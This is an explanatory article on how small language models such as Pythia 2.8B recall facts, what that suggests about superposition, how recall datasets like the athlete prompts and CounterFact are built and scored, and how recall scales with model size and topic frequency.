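# Factual recall in small language models and the evidence for superposition

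## Facts, transformer layers and superposition

A language model is a neural network that estimates how probable each possible next piece of a text is. After "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a well-trained model gives "basketball" a high probability, although the prompt does not contain the answer. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, must therefore store the link between the man and the sport. Researchers call retrieving such a link factual recall. They study it partly for its own sake and partly because it bears on the superposition hypothesis, the claim that neural networks represent more features of their input than they have dimensions or neurons. Much of the work uses small models, from one-layer toy models to models with about 3 billion parameters, because they take little enough compute to analyze component by component.

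Here, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and attribute, such as (Michael Jordan, plays the sport of, basketball) or (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). The subject is an entity, meaning a person, place or thing. Each triple has one short answer that an experimenter can check, which is most of what the experiments need. The format is still crude, because it leaves out dates and degrees of certainty and doesn't distinguish between the well-known people called Michael Jordan.

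### From prompt to prediction

Researchers have tested small language models with prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", using many different athletes and often putting one solved example first. This section uses Pythia 2.8B as its example model, from a family of openly available models by the research group EleutherAI. Like nearly all current language models, it is a transformer. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reports that it has 32 layers, vectors of 2,560 numbers, and 10,240 neurons per layer, or 327,680 in all. The smallest Pythia model in that study, with 70 million parameters, has 6 layers and 12,288 neurons.

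A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. " Michael" and " Jordan" are one token each, while rarer surnames break into several. The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. At this stage the vector for " Jordan" is the same whether the text is about the basketball player or the country.

The residual stream is a running vector at each token position that starts as the embedding. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Two kinds of component write to the stream.

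Attention heads move information between positions. At " Jordan", a head computes a query vector from the stream and takes its dot product with the key vectors at that position and every earlier one. It turns these scores into weights that sum to one, then adds the weighted sum of the value vectors from those positions to the " Jordan" stream. A head can bring "the previous token was Michael" to the " Jordan" position, but it can't bring information about " Jordan" back to the "Michael" position, because heads can't draw on later text. The last token of a name is therefore the earliest position where information about the whole name can be combined, and much of the work in recall experiments focuses there.

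MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron) work on each position separately. Leaving attention aside, an MLP layer changes the stream h at one position as follows:

h → h + W_out σ(W_in γ(h) + b_in) + b_out

γ rescales the vector to a standard size, W_in maps it to 10,240 numbers, σ applies a non-linear function to each number separately, and W_out maps the result back to 2,560 numbers. Each of the 10,240 hidden units is a neuron. A neuron has its own input weights, which determine what it responds to, and output weights, which form a vector that it adds to the stream in proportion to its activation. The simplest choice for σ is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Pythia uses the GELU, a smooth variant of the ReLU.

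One neuron of this kind could store a fact. Let x be 1 when the stream carries "Michael" and 0 otherwise, and let y do the same for "Jordan". A neuron that computes ReLU(x + y − 1) outputs 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise, so it acts as a logical AND. If its output weights point in the direction that stands for "plays basketball", the model has looked up Jordan's sport. Gurnee and colleagues describe this as a key-value store, with the Eiffel Tower and Paris as their example. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe the same mechanism for the Golden Gate Bridge but warn that it is idealised. Features rarely line up with single neurons, and in practice the weights map one spread-out direction onto another.

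The model has to output the answer after " of", four tokens later. An attention head in a later layer can copy the sport from the " Jordan" position to the " of" position. A final matrix then converts the last stream vector into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. The softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). If " basketball" scores 2 points more than " baseball", it is about 7.4 times as probable.

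The architecture permits all this, and experimenters have three main tools for testing whether trained models work this way.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. To probe for an athlete's sport, the experimenter collects the vectors at the last token of each athlete's name, labels them by sport, fits a linear classifier to some of them and scores it on the rest. A good score shows that a linear map can extract the sport from that layer, but not that the model extracts it or even has a feature for it. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) describes a network with one neuron for each combination of colour and shape. A probe will find "red" there by adding up the neurons for red circles, red squares and so on, even though the network has no feature for red itself.

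Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, its average, or its value on some other input. If the model's answer gets worse, the model depended on that component. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because another component may do the same job.

Patching copies activations from one run into another. Suppose the model processes a prompt about Michael Jordan, then the same prompt with the name changed to Babe Ruth, who played baseball. If copying one vector from the Jordan run into the Ruth run shifts the answer towards basketball, that vector carries at least some of the information that distinguishes the two men.

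### Five features in two dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. There is no fully agreed definition, but most researchers assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the length of the activation vector along that direction gives the feature's strength. This fits how neurons work, because a neuron can pick out a direction with a single dot product. It also seems to limit an n-dimensional space to n features, because only n directions can be mutually perpendicular. Superposition allows more features by letting their directions overlap.

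A plane is enough to see how. Draw five unit vectors, A to E, at equal angles of 72°, and let each stand for a feature. Neighbours overlap by cos 72° = 0.31, and vectors two steps apart by cos 144° = −0.81. Suppose A is present at strength 1 and the others are absent. Dot products with the five directions give 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, where the true values are 1 and four zeros. The four errors are interference. Now subtract 0.31 from every reading and apply a ReLU. All four errors disappear, A keeps a reading of 0.69, and a constant factor restores it to 1. Five on-or-off features have passed through two dimensions intact. (A graded feature would fare worse: at strength 0.3, A itself would fall below the threshold.)

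The scheme fails when two or more features are present together. If A and C are both present, the readings are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50 and −0.50. B has the highest reading although it is absent, and it is the only feature left after the subtraction. If each feature is independently present on half of all inputs, two or more are present together 81 per cent of the time and the scheme is useless. If each is present on one input in a hundred, this happens on about one input in a thousand, while exactly one feature is present on 48 in a thousand. Interference is therefore tolerable when features are sparse, meaning that they are usually absent.

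Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. In alternating interference, one feature is present and could be mistaken for another, which a threshold handles well. Simultaneous interference is harder to handle because both features are present and the model has to distinguish them from one unusually strong feature. If features are independent and each occurs with probability p, the chance of alternating interference is proportional to p and that of simultaneous interference to p². The benefit of representing a feature is also proportional to p, so as features get rarer, simultaneous interference falls faster than the benefit.

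Two dimensions also leave unusually little room for superposition. The number of directions that are almost perpendicular to one another, within a fixed tolerance, grows exponentially with the dimension, so a space of 2,560 dimensions has far more of them than one might expect from a plane.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), counts features as being in superposition only if their directions overlap and a single decoder from a stated class can recover each one to within a stated tolerance. The second condition is needed because overlap alone doesn't show that the features can be recovered. The class of decoder matters a good deal. When two sparse features are stored in one dimension, the best linear decoder recovers half the variance of each, while a ReLU decoder recovers nearly all of it as the features become rarer.

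### Toy models of superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that networks arrive at the pentagon in training, under the right conditions. Most current work on superposition builds on this paper, which traces the idea to earlier work by Arora and colleagues on word embeddings. That work suggested that the vector of a word with several meanings is a superposition of vectors for the separate meanings.

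Their networks learn to squeeze a list of n feature values x through m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and to rebuild it on the other side:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction that the network assigns to feature i. In the artificial inputs, every feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an importance I_i, which weights its squared error in the training loss. For comparison, the team trained a linear version of the network without the ReLU.

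With five features and two dimensions, the features the network keeps depend on their sparsity, S. When the features are dense, the network represents the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it keeps four, in two pairs whose members point in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it keeps all five, arranged as a pentagon. The linear version keeps only the two most important features, however sparse the data.

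The reason shows up in the loss. For a linear network it behaves roughly like

Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j · W_i)²

The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features, and the right-hand sum rises as their directions overlap. In the linear case, the penalty for overlap always cancels the gain from an extra feature. With a ReLU, negative overlaps add no penalty when only one feature is active, because the ReLU sets them to zero. A slightly negative bias b removes small positive overlaps as well, by the same arithmetic as in the plane.

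Elhage and colleagues also measure how much of a dimension each feature gets. They divide ‖W_i‖², the squared length of feature i's vector, by the sum of the squared projections of all the features onto that vector's direction. For a pentagon of unit vectors the sum is 1 + 2(0.31)² + 2(0.81)² = 2.5, so each feature has 2/5 of a dimension. Each feature in an opposed pair has 1/2.

Another experiment is relevant to facts because it tests computation as well as storage. Networks were trained to output the absolute value of each of 100 features using 40 neurons. A simple solution uses two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons would cover 20 features. On dense inputs, each neuron served a single feature. When the features were sparse enough, the networks used neurons that each served several features, and computed useful approximations for more features than they had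 neurons.

The experimenters made up the features in these networks, so they know the full list and can check every direction against it, which is not possible with a language model. Elhage and colleagues themselves call it very unclear what carries over to real networks. More recently, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact".

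### Polysemantic, distributed, superposed

Much of the confusion in this area comes from taking evidence for one thing as evidence for a neighbouring one. Four need keeping apart.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, such as dice and poetry. Superposition is only one possible explanation. For example, if two features point along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) in the space of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features. This is a rotation rather than superposition, because the features are perpendicular and don't outnumber the neurons. Such rotations are expected in the residual stream, since rotating the whole stream and adjusting the weights to match gives exactly the same model. They are more surprising in an MLP layer, where σ acts on each neuron separately and so encourages features to line up with neurons.

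In a distributed representation, conversely, one feature is spread over several neurons. Olah points out that the term covers two different strategies, composition and superposition. For example, four colours and four shapes make 16 combinations, which take 16 neurons if each combination has its own. Composition uses one neuron per colour and one per shape, 8 in total, and represents a red square by activating two of them. An arbitrary four-digit binary code takes only 4 neurons and is the most extreme form of superposition. Composition lets features combine freely and lets a later layer pick out everything red. The binary code loses most of that flexibility but fits more unrelated items into the same number of neurons. The two strategies compete for the same space, although they can mix when only a few features occur together.

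Superposition in representation means that a vector holds more features than it has dimensions. Earlier layers have already computed these features, and the vector only stores them for later layers to use. The residual stream is the natural place to look for this kind of superposition.

Computation in superposition means that a layer computes more functions of its inputs than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in many of them. The absolute-value networks did this. Computation in superposition is less well understood than representation in superposition, because interference no longer reduces to a dot product between two directions. Errors pass through the non-linearity, and Gurnee and colleagues say its effect on them is largely unknown.

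Gurnee and colleagues also point out that polysemanticity and distribution are local properties, which a study of one neuron or one feature can demonstrate, while superposition is a global one. Establishing superposition requires showing that there are more features than neurons or dimensions, and finding polysemantic neurons, however many, does not show this. Superposed features also don't have to be distributed. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons, each of which represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. These neurons represent 200 features, with no feature spread over more than one neuron, and the surrounding context determines which of its two features a neuron has detected.

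### Why facts

Facts are a promising place to look for superposition in a language model, partly because there are always more of them to learn. A model can fully learn a rule of grammar, but each new fact still improves prediction a little on the rare occasions when it comes up. Elhage and colleagues note that language models have information about them and other people with only a modest public presence, whose names presumably make up well under one in a million tokens. Features that rare are far sparser than any in the pentagon example. Gurnee and colleagues guess that GPT-3, a much larger model with about 5 million neurons, has information on more people than it has neurons. The guess is plausible, but it supports superposition only if each person has their own feature, which is disputed.

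Facts of the same kind also rarely interfere with each other. A model hardly ever needs Michael Jordan's sport and Babe Ruth's sport at the same token position, because only one name ends at each position. The failure in which A and C together produced a phantom B should therefore be rare. Gurnee and colleagues make the same argument for short fixed phrases such as "social security", which are mutually exclusive and either present or absent. The argument is weaker for different kinds of attribute. Jordan's sport, team and nationality belong on the same token, so their directions cannot overlap with as little interference as the detectors for different people.

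Because people share first names and surnames, a model cannot in general store a person's sport in the embedding of either token. Adding the two embeddings does not help. Suppose Michael Jordan and David Smith play basketball, while Michael Smith and David Jordan do not. If each token contributes a fixed amount to a "basketball" score, the two players' scores have the same total as the two non-players' scores, because each pair contains the same four tokens. No threshold can therefore separate the players from the non-players. The model needs something non-linear that responds to the combination of tokens, such as the AND neuron above, and MLP layers are the obvious candidate. If there are more names to recognise than neurons, and each name needs its own detector, the layers have to compute in superposition.

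Finally, an athlete's name gives only weak hints about their sport, such as the country they may come from. Knowing that Michael Jordan played basketball hardly helps someone guess what Babe Ruth played. Since there is no general rule for getting from name to sport, a model that answers correctly for hundreds of athletes must have stored most of the answers one by one.

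## How one-shot recall prompts and datasets are built and scored

A model can name an athlete's sport correctly without having stored the fact, either by guessing or by inferring a likely sport from the apparent origin of the name. Counting such answers as recall overestimates how many facts the weights hold, and the error carries over to any argument about superposition based on that number. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how experimenters choose the athletes, word the prompt and decide what counts as correct.

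### The athlete prompts

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan et al., 2023), a series of posts by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examines how Pythia 2.8B recalls the sports of about 1,500 athletes. The team was looking for a task where it expected superposition. Sports suited the team because many athletes play each one, which gives plenty of examples per answer to analyze.

The team started with several thousand athletes from Wikidata, an open database of structured facts, and used baseball, basketball and American football as the sports. It put each name into the same prompt and kept the athletes for whom Pythia 2.8B gave the right sport a probability above 50 per cent. According to Google DeepMind, Pythia 2.8B was the smallest model that could do the task competently for many athletes.

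For Michael Jordan, the prompt reads:

```
Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf
Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of
```

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) reuses the dataset with the same wording and gives the exact number of athletes as 1,567. The line break is an inference from the team's analysis, which mentions attention heads that rest on a line-break token earlier in the prompt. The team also began the prompt with a start-of-text token, which separated documents in Pythia's training data. They found, anecdotally, that the model behaves better with this token.

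The solved example is about golf because golf is not one of the three possible answers. Language models tend to repeat what they have just read, so an example that ended in "basketball" could raise basketball's score for every athlete. Copying "golf" lowers the probability of the right answer, but it doesn't favour any of the three sports over the others. The team used the same example throughout, so its results could still depend on something specific to Tiger Woods or golf.

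The model did much worse without a solved example (the zero-shot case). "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" has many grammatical continuations, and the team noticed that Pythia 2.8B put significant weight on "his" and "her", though Pythia 1.4B did not. The team guesses that the solved example prompts the model to answer with a sport, which raises the scores of all sports without changing how the model looks up the athlete.

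Suppose, using invented numbers, that only five continuations matter, and that without a solved example their logits are 5 for " his", 4 for " her", 4 for " basketball", 2 for " baseball" and 1 for " football". The softmax gives " basketball" a probability of 20 per cent. If adding the solved example raises each sport's logit by 3, that probability rises to 73 per cent and the athlete passes the filter. The example has made the stored fact easier to detect without adding to it, because " basketball" still leads " baseball" by 2 points and still has 84 per cent of the probability on the three sports.

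Two findings support the guess. First, when the team gave the model only the start marker and an athlete's name, they could still read the sport from its activations at the name's last token with only a small loss of accuracy, so the lookup doesn't need the solved example. Second, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found attention heads in Pythia 2.8B that respond to the words "plays the sport of" and raise the scores of many sports, whoever the athlete is. Some of the MLP layers' output has a similar effect. This second finding is less direct evidence because their prompts had no solved example, only the prefix "Fact:", which they say improves performance slightly. It shows that the model has a mechanism for raising the scores of all answers of one type, and a solved example could plausibly strengthen its effect.

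### What the filter lets through

Experimenters usually want to study facts that the model has stored, so they discard the ones it gets wrong. This filter also keeps lucky guesses, which look the same as recalled facts, as the team illustrates in a footnote. Suppose the starting list includes 1,000 athletes about whom the model has stored nothing, and the model picks one of the three sports at random for each. About 333 of them will pass the filter. If the list also contains 1,200 athletes whose sport the model has stored, the filtered dataset will have about 1,533 names, and 22 per cent of them will be lucky guesses.

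The 50 per cent threshold is meant to reduce the number of lucky guesses that pass. If a model has no information about which of three sports is right, and its probabilities reflect this, it gives each sport a probability of at most a third, so none of the 333 lucky guesses would pass.

Confident guesses can still pass the filter. Suppose 300 of the unknown athletes have names typical of a country where baseball is popular, and the model gives baseball a probability of 70 per cent for each. If 70 per cent of them do play baseball, 210 pass the filter and 90 fail. The dataset then contains 210 facts that the model appears to recall, although it needs only one association between a type of name and a sport. The model can also guess from a single distinctive surname. Google DeepMind's team notes that the embedding of the last name token often carries some information about the sport before any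 layer has processed it.

The difference matters for superposition because storing 210 unrelated facts might take 210 detectors, which would push a network to share neurons, while a cue that covers 210 people needs only one detector.

The discarded wrong answers can help to estimate how many of the correct answers were lucky guesses. Suppose an experimenter keeps every athlete for whom the model is confident of some sport, right or wrong, and finds w confident errors. If confident guesses are right with probability g, the expected number of lucky guesses is w × g/(1 − g). For example, 90 errors and g = 0.7 give 210 lucky guesses. In practice g is unknown, and some errors will come from false facts the model has stored, so the formula is only a rough guide. But a list with very few confident errors can't contain many lucky guesses unless the guesses are nearly always right.

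An answer with more than half the probability is always the model's top answer, so filtering guarantees that Pythia 2.8B scores 100 per cent on the finished dataset. This score doesn't measure how many athletes the model can answer correctly for, and changing the model can only lower it or leave it unchanged. Another model might get just as many athletes right but score lower on this dataset, because the athletes were selected using Pythia 2.8B's answers.

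Finally, the dataset is small enough that recalling it doesn't by itself require superposition. Pythia 2.8B has about 200 neurons for each of the 1,500 athletes, so it could use a separate neuron for each one. Any need to share neurons would have to come from everything else the model stores.

### Scoring an answer

The strictest common rule counts an answer as correct only if it has the highest score in the full vocabulary, which in Pythia has about 50,000 tokens. A restricted rule compares only the candidate answers, here the three sports. In the invented example above, when the prompt has no solved example, the model fails the strict test because " his" comes first, but passes the restricted test. The strict test measures whether the model would complete the sentence correctly, and the restricted one measures whether it can tell a basketball player from a baseball player. Other rules fall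 in between. Chughtai and colleagues count an answer as correct if it is among the ten highest-scoring tokens, although in their dataset the right answer usually came first. A top-ten rule would be too lenient for the athletes, since a model that ranked all three sports above every other token would always pass.

The logit difference, a finer measure, is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, such as " basketball" minus " baseball" for Michael Jordan. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves it unchanged, and because it is linear in the logits, the direct contributions of separate components can be added up. These properties make it convenient for finding components that distinguish one athlete from another. But Chughtai and colleagues point out that it leaves out how the model arrives at the right type of answer, because a component that raises all sports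 equally has no effect on the difference. In the invented example, the logit difference would not show any of the benefit of the solved example.

Experimenters also choose between hard and soft measures. Accuracy is a hard measure because it changes only when another answer overtakes the right one. The usual soft measure is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer. If an ablation lowers that probability from 90 to 55 per cent, accuracy stays the same while the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.60. When Google DeepMind's team cut connections between MLP layers, loss changed much more than accuracy, so the team treats soft measures as better guides to whether a component matters. To find where the model first identifies the sport, however, it chose accuracy, because it expected later heads mostly to amplify an answer already present.

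The three sports are single tokens, but most answers are longer, which makes them harder to score. For a test of nine facts about Michael Jordan, the team scored only the first token of each answer, such as "North" for North Carolina, "Chicago" for the Chicago Bulls, and "Space" for *Space Jam*. This is reasonable if the rest follows easily from the first token, but it can credit a model that doesn't know the full answer. "North" also begins "North Dakota", and a model that connects Jordan with Chicago but doesn't know his team would still get the Bulls right.

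Scores also need to be compared with a baseline. With three equally common sports, random guessing gets 33 per cent. If 60 per cent of the athletes in a dataset played baseball, a model that always answered "baseball" would get 60 per cent without distinguishing one athlete from another. Experimenters can balance the classes, report accuracy for each sport separately, or at least state the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

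Probes also need to be scored on names left out of their training, because a linear classifier with more inputs than training examples can generally fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. An 80/20 split of 1,500 athletes leaves 1,200 for training, while each activation vector in Pythia 2.8B has 2,560 numbers, so a probe's accuracy on the training names is not useful evidence. Google DeepMind's team trained its probes on 80 per cent of the names, scored them on the rest, and repeated this with ten different random splits because the results were noisy. Some noise is expected with test sets this small. On 300 names, an accuracy of 85 per cent has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and the team had fewer than 300 test names because it used only athletes with two-token names for this experiment.

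Testing with a single prompt can also be misleading. Guo and colleagues used the one-shot prompt to train three larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 of the athletes. They then asked for the same facts as multiple-choice questions with four options. When they had changed only the layers that seem to look up the athlete, the new answers carried over to the multiple-choice format. When they had changed other parts of the model, or all of it, the new answers mostly didn't carry over, and the gap in accuracy was more than 40 percentage points. Models that did well on the original prompt could therefore differ greatly in how they stored the fact.

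Using paraphrases is the easiest way to guard against this, and varying the solved example is nearly as easy. An experimenter could rotate examples about golf, tennis, swimming and boxing, then report the average score and how much it varies. If the score depends heavily on the example, the prompt is affecting more than the format of the answer.

### The general fact datasets

The athlete set covers one relation with three possible answers. Much of the other work on recall uses larger collections with many relations, four of which come up repeatedly. Petroni and colleagues built LAMA to test whether language models could serve as knowledge bases. ParaRel, by Elazar and colleagues, adds alternative wordings for the same relation, such as "was born in" and "is originally from". Meng and colleagues built CounterFact for experiments that edit a model's weights. It pairs each true answer with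 a false one and adds test prompts to check that the edit changes the answers to paraphrases but not to "neighborhood" prompts about similar subjects. PopQA, by Mallen and colleagues, records how popular each subject is, so that researchers can compare famous entities with obscure ones.

| Dataset | Contents | Size | Main weakness for studying recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA (2019) | Facts from Wikidata and other collections, with fill-in-the-blank prompts | About 34,000 facts and 41 relations in the Wikidata part | Names and prompts can give the answer away |
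| ParaRel (2021) | Several wordings for each relation, mostly for use with LAMA's facts | 328 wordings for 38 relations | Some wordings are awkward or ambiguous |
| CounterFact (2022) | True facts, each with a false alternative | About 22,000 records | Many answers are guessable, and some prompts are faulty |
| PopQA (2023) | Questions made from Wikidata facts, with Wikipedia page views | About 14,000 questions | Page views measure interest in a subject, not how often a particular fact appears in training text |

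*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of these weaknesses. The ParaRel wording "was created in" is meant to elicit a place, but a year is at least as natural an answer. LAMA lists Haydn Bendall as coming from Essex, so "England" is marked wrong even though Essex is in England.

Saynova and colleagues' most detailed check used the 1,209 CounterFact facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, completes correctly. Meng and colleagues had used these same facts in an influential study of where the model stores its knowledge. For 510 of them, or 42 per cent, Saynova and colleagues found a cue that could have produced the answer without any knowledge of the subject. The cue was in the wording of the prompt in 335 cases, in a person's name in 155, and in both in 20. Judging by page views, about 365 facts concerned subjects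 so obscure that the model had probably not memorised them. After both tests, about 478 facts, or 40 per cent, still looked like real recall.

Some prompts in the dataset have obvious faults. One asks which sport a person plays and ends with "the sport of ice", so "hockey" follows regardless of the person. Every prompt ending with "is affiliated with the religion of" had the answer Islam. Eight prompts contained the word "not" and so stated the opposite of the fact they were supposed to test. These faults came from text that a language model wrote between the subject and the blank to make the prompts more fluent.

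The count of 510 needs some caution, since the presence of a cue doesn't prove that the model relied on it. GPT-2 XL may well have stored the fact that Giuseppe Angeli is Italian and also be able to infer it from his name. On the other hand, the tests miss some cues. Saynova and colleagues also couldn't check for unstable guesses, because CounterFact has only one main prompt per fact.

The general datasets cover more kinds of facts than the athlete dataset, which matters because a result about three sports may not hold for birthplaces or capitals. But they have fewer examples of each answer. Guo and colleagues could train probes for the three sports but not for CounterFact, whose answers don't fall into a few classes.

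### Separating recall from guesswork

Saynova and colleagues tested whether mixing recalled facts with guesses in a dataset affects conclusions about how recall works. They built a separate dataset for each kind of prediction, for GPT-2 XL and for two larger models, Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The datasets cover seven relations, such as place of birth and country of citizenship.

A prediction counts as confident if it is among the model's three most likely answers for at least five wordings of the same question. It counts as guesswork if it appears for only one wording and the subject is obscure.

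Three tests were used to find predictions that rest on shallow cues, or heuristics. The first checks whether the answer overlaps with the subject, as when the model completes "San Salcos, the capital of" with "Sal". The second asks the model where the person's name is common and checks whether it gives the same place. The third replaces the subject with a pronoun. If the model also completes "She was born in" with "London", then its answer of London for the named person is weak evidence that it knows anything about her.

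The heuristics dataset uses invented people, places and organisations, because a model can't have memorised facts about them. An example counted as exact recall only if the subject was real and fairly popular, and the prediction was correct, confident and free of all three cues. A comparison set contains ordinary Wikipedia sentences whose next word is not a fact.

| Kind of prediction | Example from GPT-2 XL | Prompts (facts) | Fall in probability when the last position can't attend to the subject |
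|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" | 1,322 (191) | 80% |
| Heuristics | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" → "Ukraine" | 8,352 (1,868) | Little or none |
| Guesswork | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → "Russia" (correct: Berlin) | 3,282 (3,181) | 40% |
| Ordinary text | "Nara also enjoyed success in the" → "singles" | 1,000 | 7% |

The last column comes from an experiment that blocks attention from the final position to the subject in a window of nine layers. Earlier work by Geva and colleagues on CounterFact found a fall of about 60 per cent, which lies between the figures for exact recall and guesswork. Saynova and colleagues conclude that the earlier figure seems to be an average over the two. That is plausible, given the number of doubtful facts in CounterFact, but other differences between the datasets could also explain it.

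Their other main experiment used causal tracing, a form of patching that Meng and colleagues introduced. The experimenter runs the model once normally and once with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, which usually makes the original answer less likely. In a third run, the noise stays but the experimenter restores one activation from the normal run. The recovery of the answer shows how much that activation matters:

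effect = (P_restored − P_noised) / |P_normal − P_noised|

If the answer has a probability of 0.60 in the normal run, 0.10 with noise and 0.35 after the restoration, the effect is 0.5, because the restoration recovers half of the probability lost to the noise.

For exact recall, the effect peaked clearly in the middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject, a pattern that Meng and colleagues had taken as a sign of stored facts. The other three datasets didn't show this pattern. For guesswork and ordinary text, late layers at the final position of the prompt mattered most, and for heuristics no single position stood out.

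Then they mixed about 330 prompts each from exact recall, heuristics and guesswork. The average again peaked at the last token of the subject, although two-thirds of the prompts didn't produce a peak there on their own. Seen alone, this average would suggest that the model completes facts by looking them up in its middle layers, which is wrong for most of the data. The two Llama models gave similar results.

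It is less certain that the type of prediction explains the whole difference, because the datasets also differ in other ways. Every answer in the exact-recall set is correct, its subjects are better known, and the heuristics set contains no real subjects. The main results use the predictions with the highest probabilities in each set, and when Saynova and colleagues repeated the tracing with low-probability predictions, the final position became more important. They acknowledge that their measure of confidence needs improvement and that their tests for cues miss some cases. For example, GPT-2 XL confidently linked an invented person named Nina Schopenhauer with philosophy, and none of the tests caught it. Whatever the exact cause of the difference, an average over all correct answers can describe a mechanism that only some of them use.

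The athlete dataset would benefit from similar tests. Its threshold deals with uncertain guesses, but the team applied it to a single wording, and it can't detect confident answers that come from a cue. A researcher could replace the athlete with "He", or insert invented names of different origins, and see how often one sport gets more than 50 per cent. If this almost never happens, few of the 1,500 answers are likely to be inferences from the type of name. (Training a model from scratch on invented facts excludes such cues by design, at the cost of less natural text.)

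Strict filtering also limits what a dataset can be used to study. Only 191 facts passed every test for GPT-2 XL, and they are skewed towards well-known subjects. That is enough to compare patterns of causal tracing, but very few for studying how a network packs large numbers of facts into its neurons. Rare facts, for which the argument for superposition is strongest, are the most likely to be filtered out.

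### A checklist for recall datasets

- **Prompt:** Publish the full text, including line breaks and start markers. Use several solved examples in rotation, with answers outside the set of candidates.
- **Selection:** Report how many names went in, how many passed the filter, and how many confident answers were wrong.
- **Cues:** Ask the same question with a pronoun and with invented names. Check for overlap between subject and answer.
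- **Stability:** Require the same answer to several wordings, and try at least one other format, such as multiple choice.
- **Scoring:** Give accuracy over the full vocabulary and over the candidate answers, next to the score for always choosing the most common answer. Say so if only the first token counts.
- **Probes:** Test them on names that they did not see in training, over several random splits.
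- **Analysis:** Keep recalled answers, answers from cues and guesses apart, and show results for each before averaging.

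## Which facts models recall as size and frequency change

If superposition limits what a language model can store, recall should be worst for rare facts in small models and improve as the model grows or as the fact appears more often in training. Researchers can test this using only the model's answers. Models do show this pattern, but several explanations that don't involve overlapping directions also predict it.

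In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that models' accuracy on a question rises with the number of training documents that contain the relevant entity. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), they also found that BLOOM models' accuracy on rare facts rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. Mallen and colleagues, who built the PopQA dataset, found in the same year that models answer reliably from memory only about popular entities.

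### One formula for size and frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, using the same prompt with no solved example. They had no access to the models' training text, so they estimated how well it covers each topic by the number of works on that topic in OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works. "Energy" has 8.6 million works there, and "school dropout prevention in rural areas" has 32.

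SourceVerify, an automated service, looked up each reference and compared its title, identifier, authors, year and venue with the real record. Matching fields raise the score and contradictory ones lower it. For example, a reference with the right title and authors, the wrong year, an unconfirmed journal and no identifier scores 0.40. A language model then judged whether the reference fits the topic, and the reference's quality is the product of the two scores. Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four authors checked it against human raters. The service agreed with the raters 94.4 per cent of the time and never accepted a fabricated reference.

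The main fit uses 16 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions (the only unit that fits the paper's scores), S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Take a model with 1 billion parameters and the topic of rural school dropout. The size term is zero because log₁₀ 1 = 0. The topic term is 0.46 × 1.51 = 0.69, which gives z = −4.50 and a predicted quality of 0.01. The same calculation for other cases gives:

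| Parameters | Rural school dropout (32 works) | Malaria prevention (13,463) | Climate change (1.2 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 8 billion | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| 405 billion | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.81 |

In this formula, doubling the parameters helps as much as multiplying the number of works on a topic by about nine. A model with 1 billion parameters would need roughly 190 billion works on a topic to reach a quality of 0.5, which is more than any real topic has.

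The table has very little data on small models, since only one of the 16 models, Llama 3.2 1B, has fewer than 3 billion parameters. It averaged 0.08, while the formula gives 0.05, and SourceVerify could verify only 22 of its 215 references. Eight of its nine references on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Smith and colleagues say that their theory probably breaks down for models this small.

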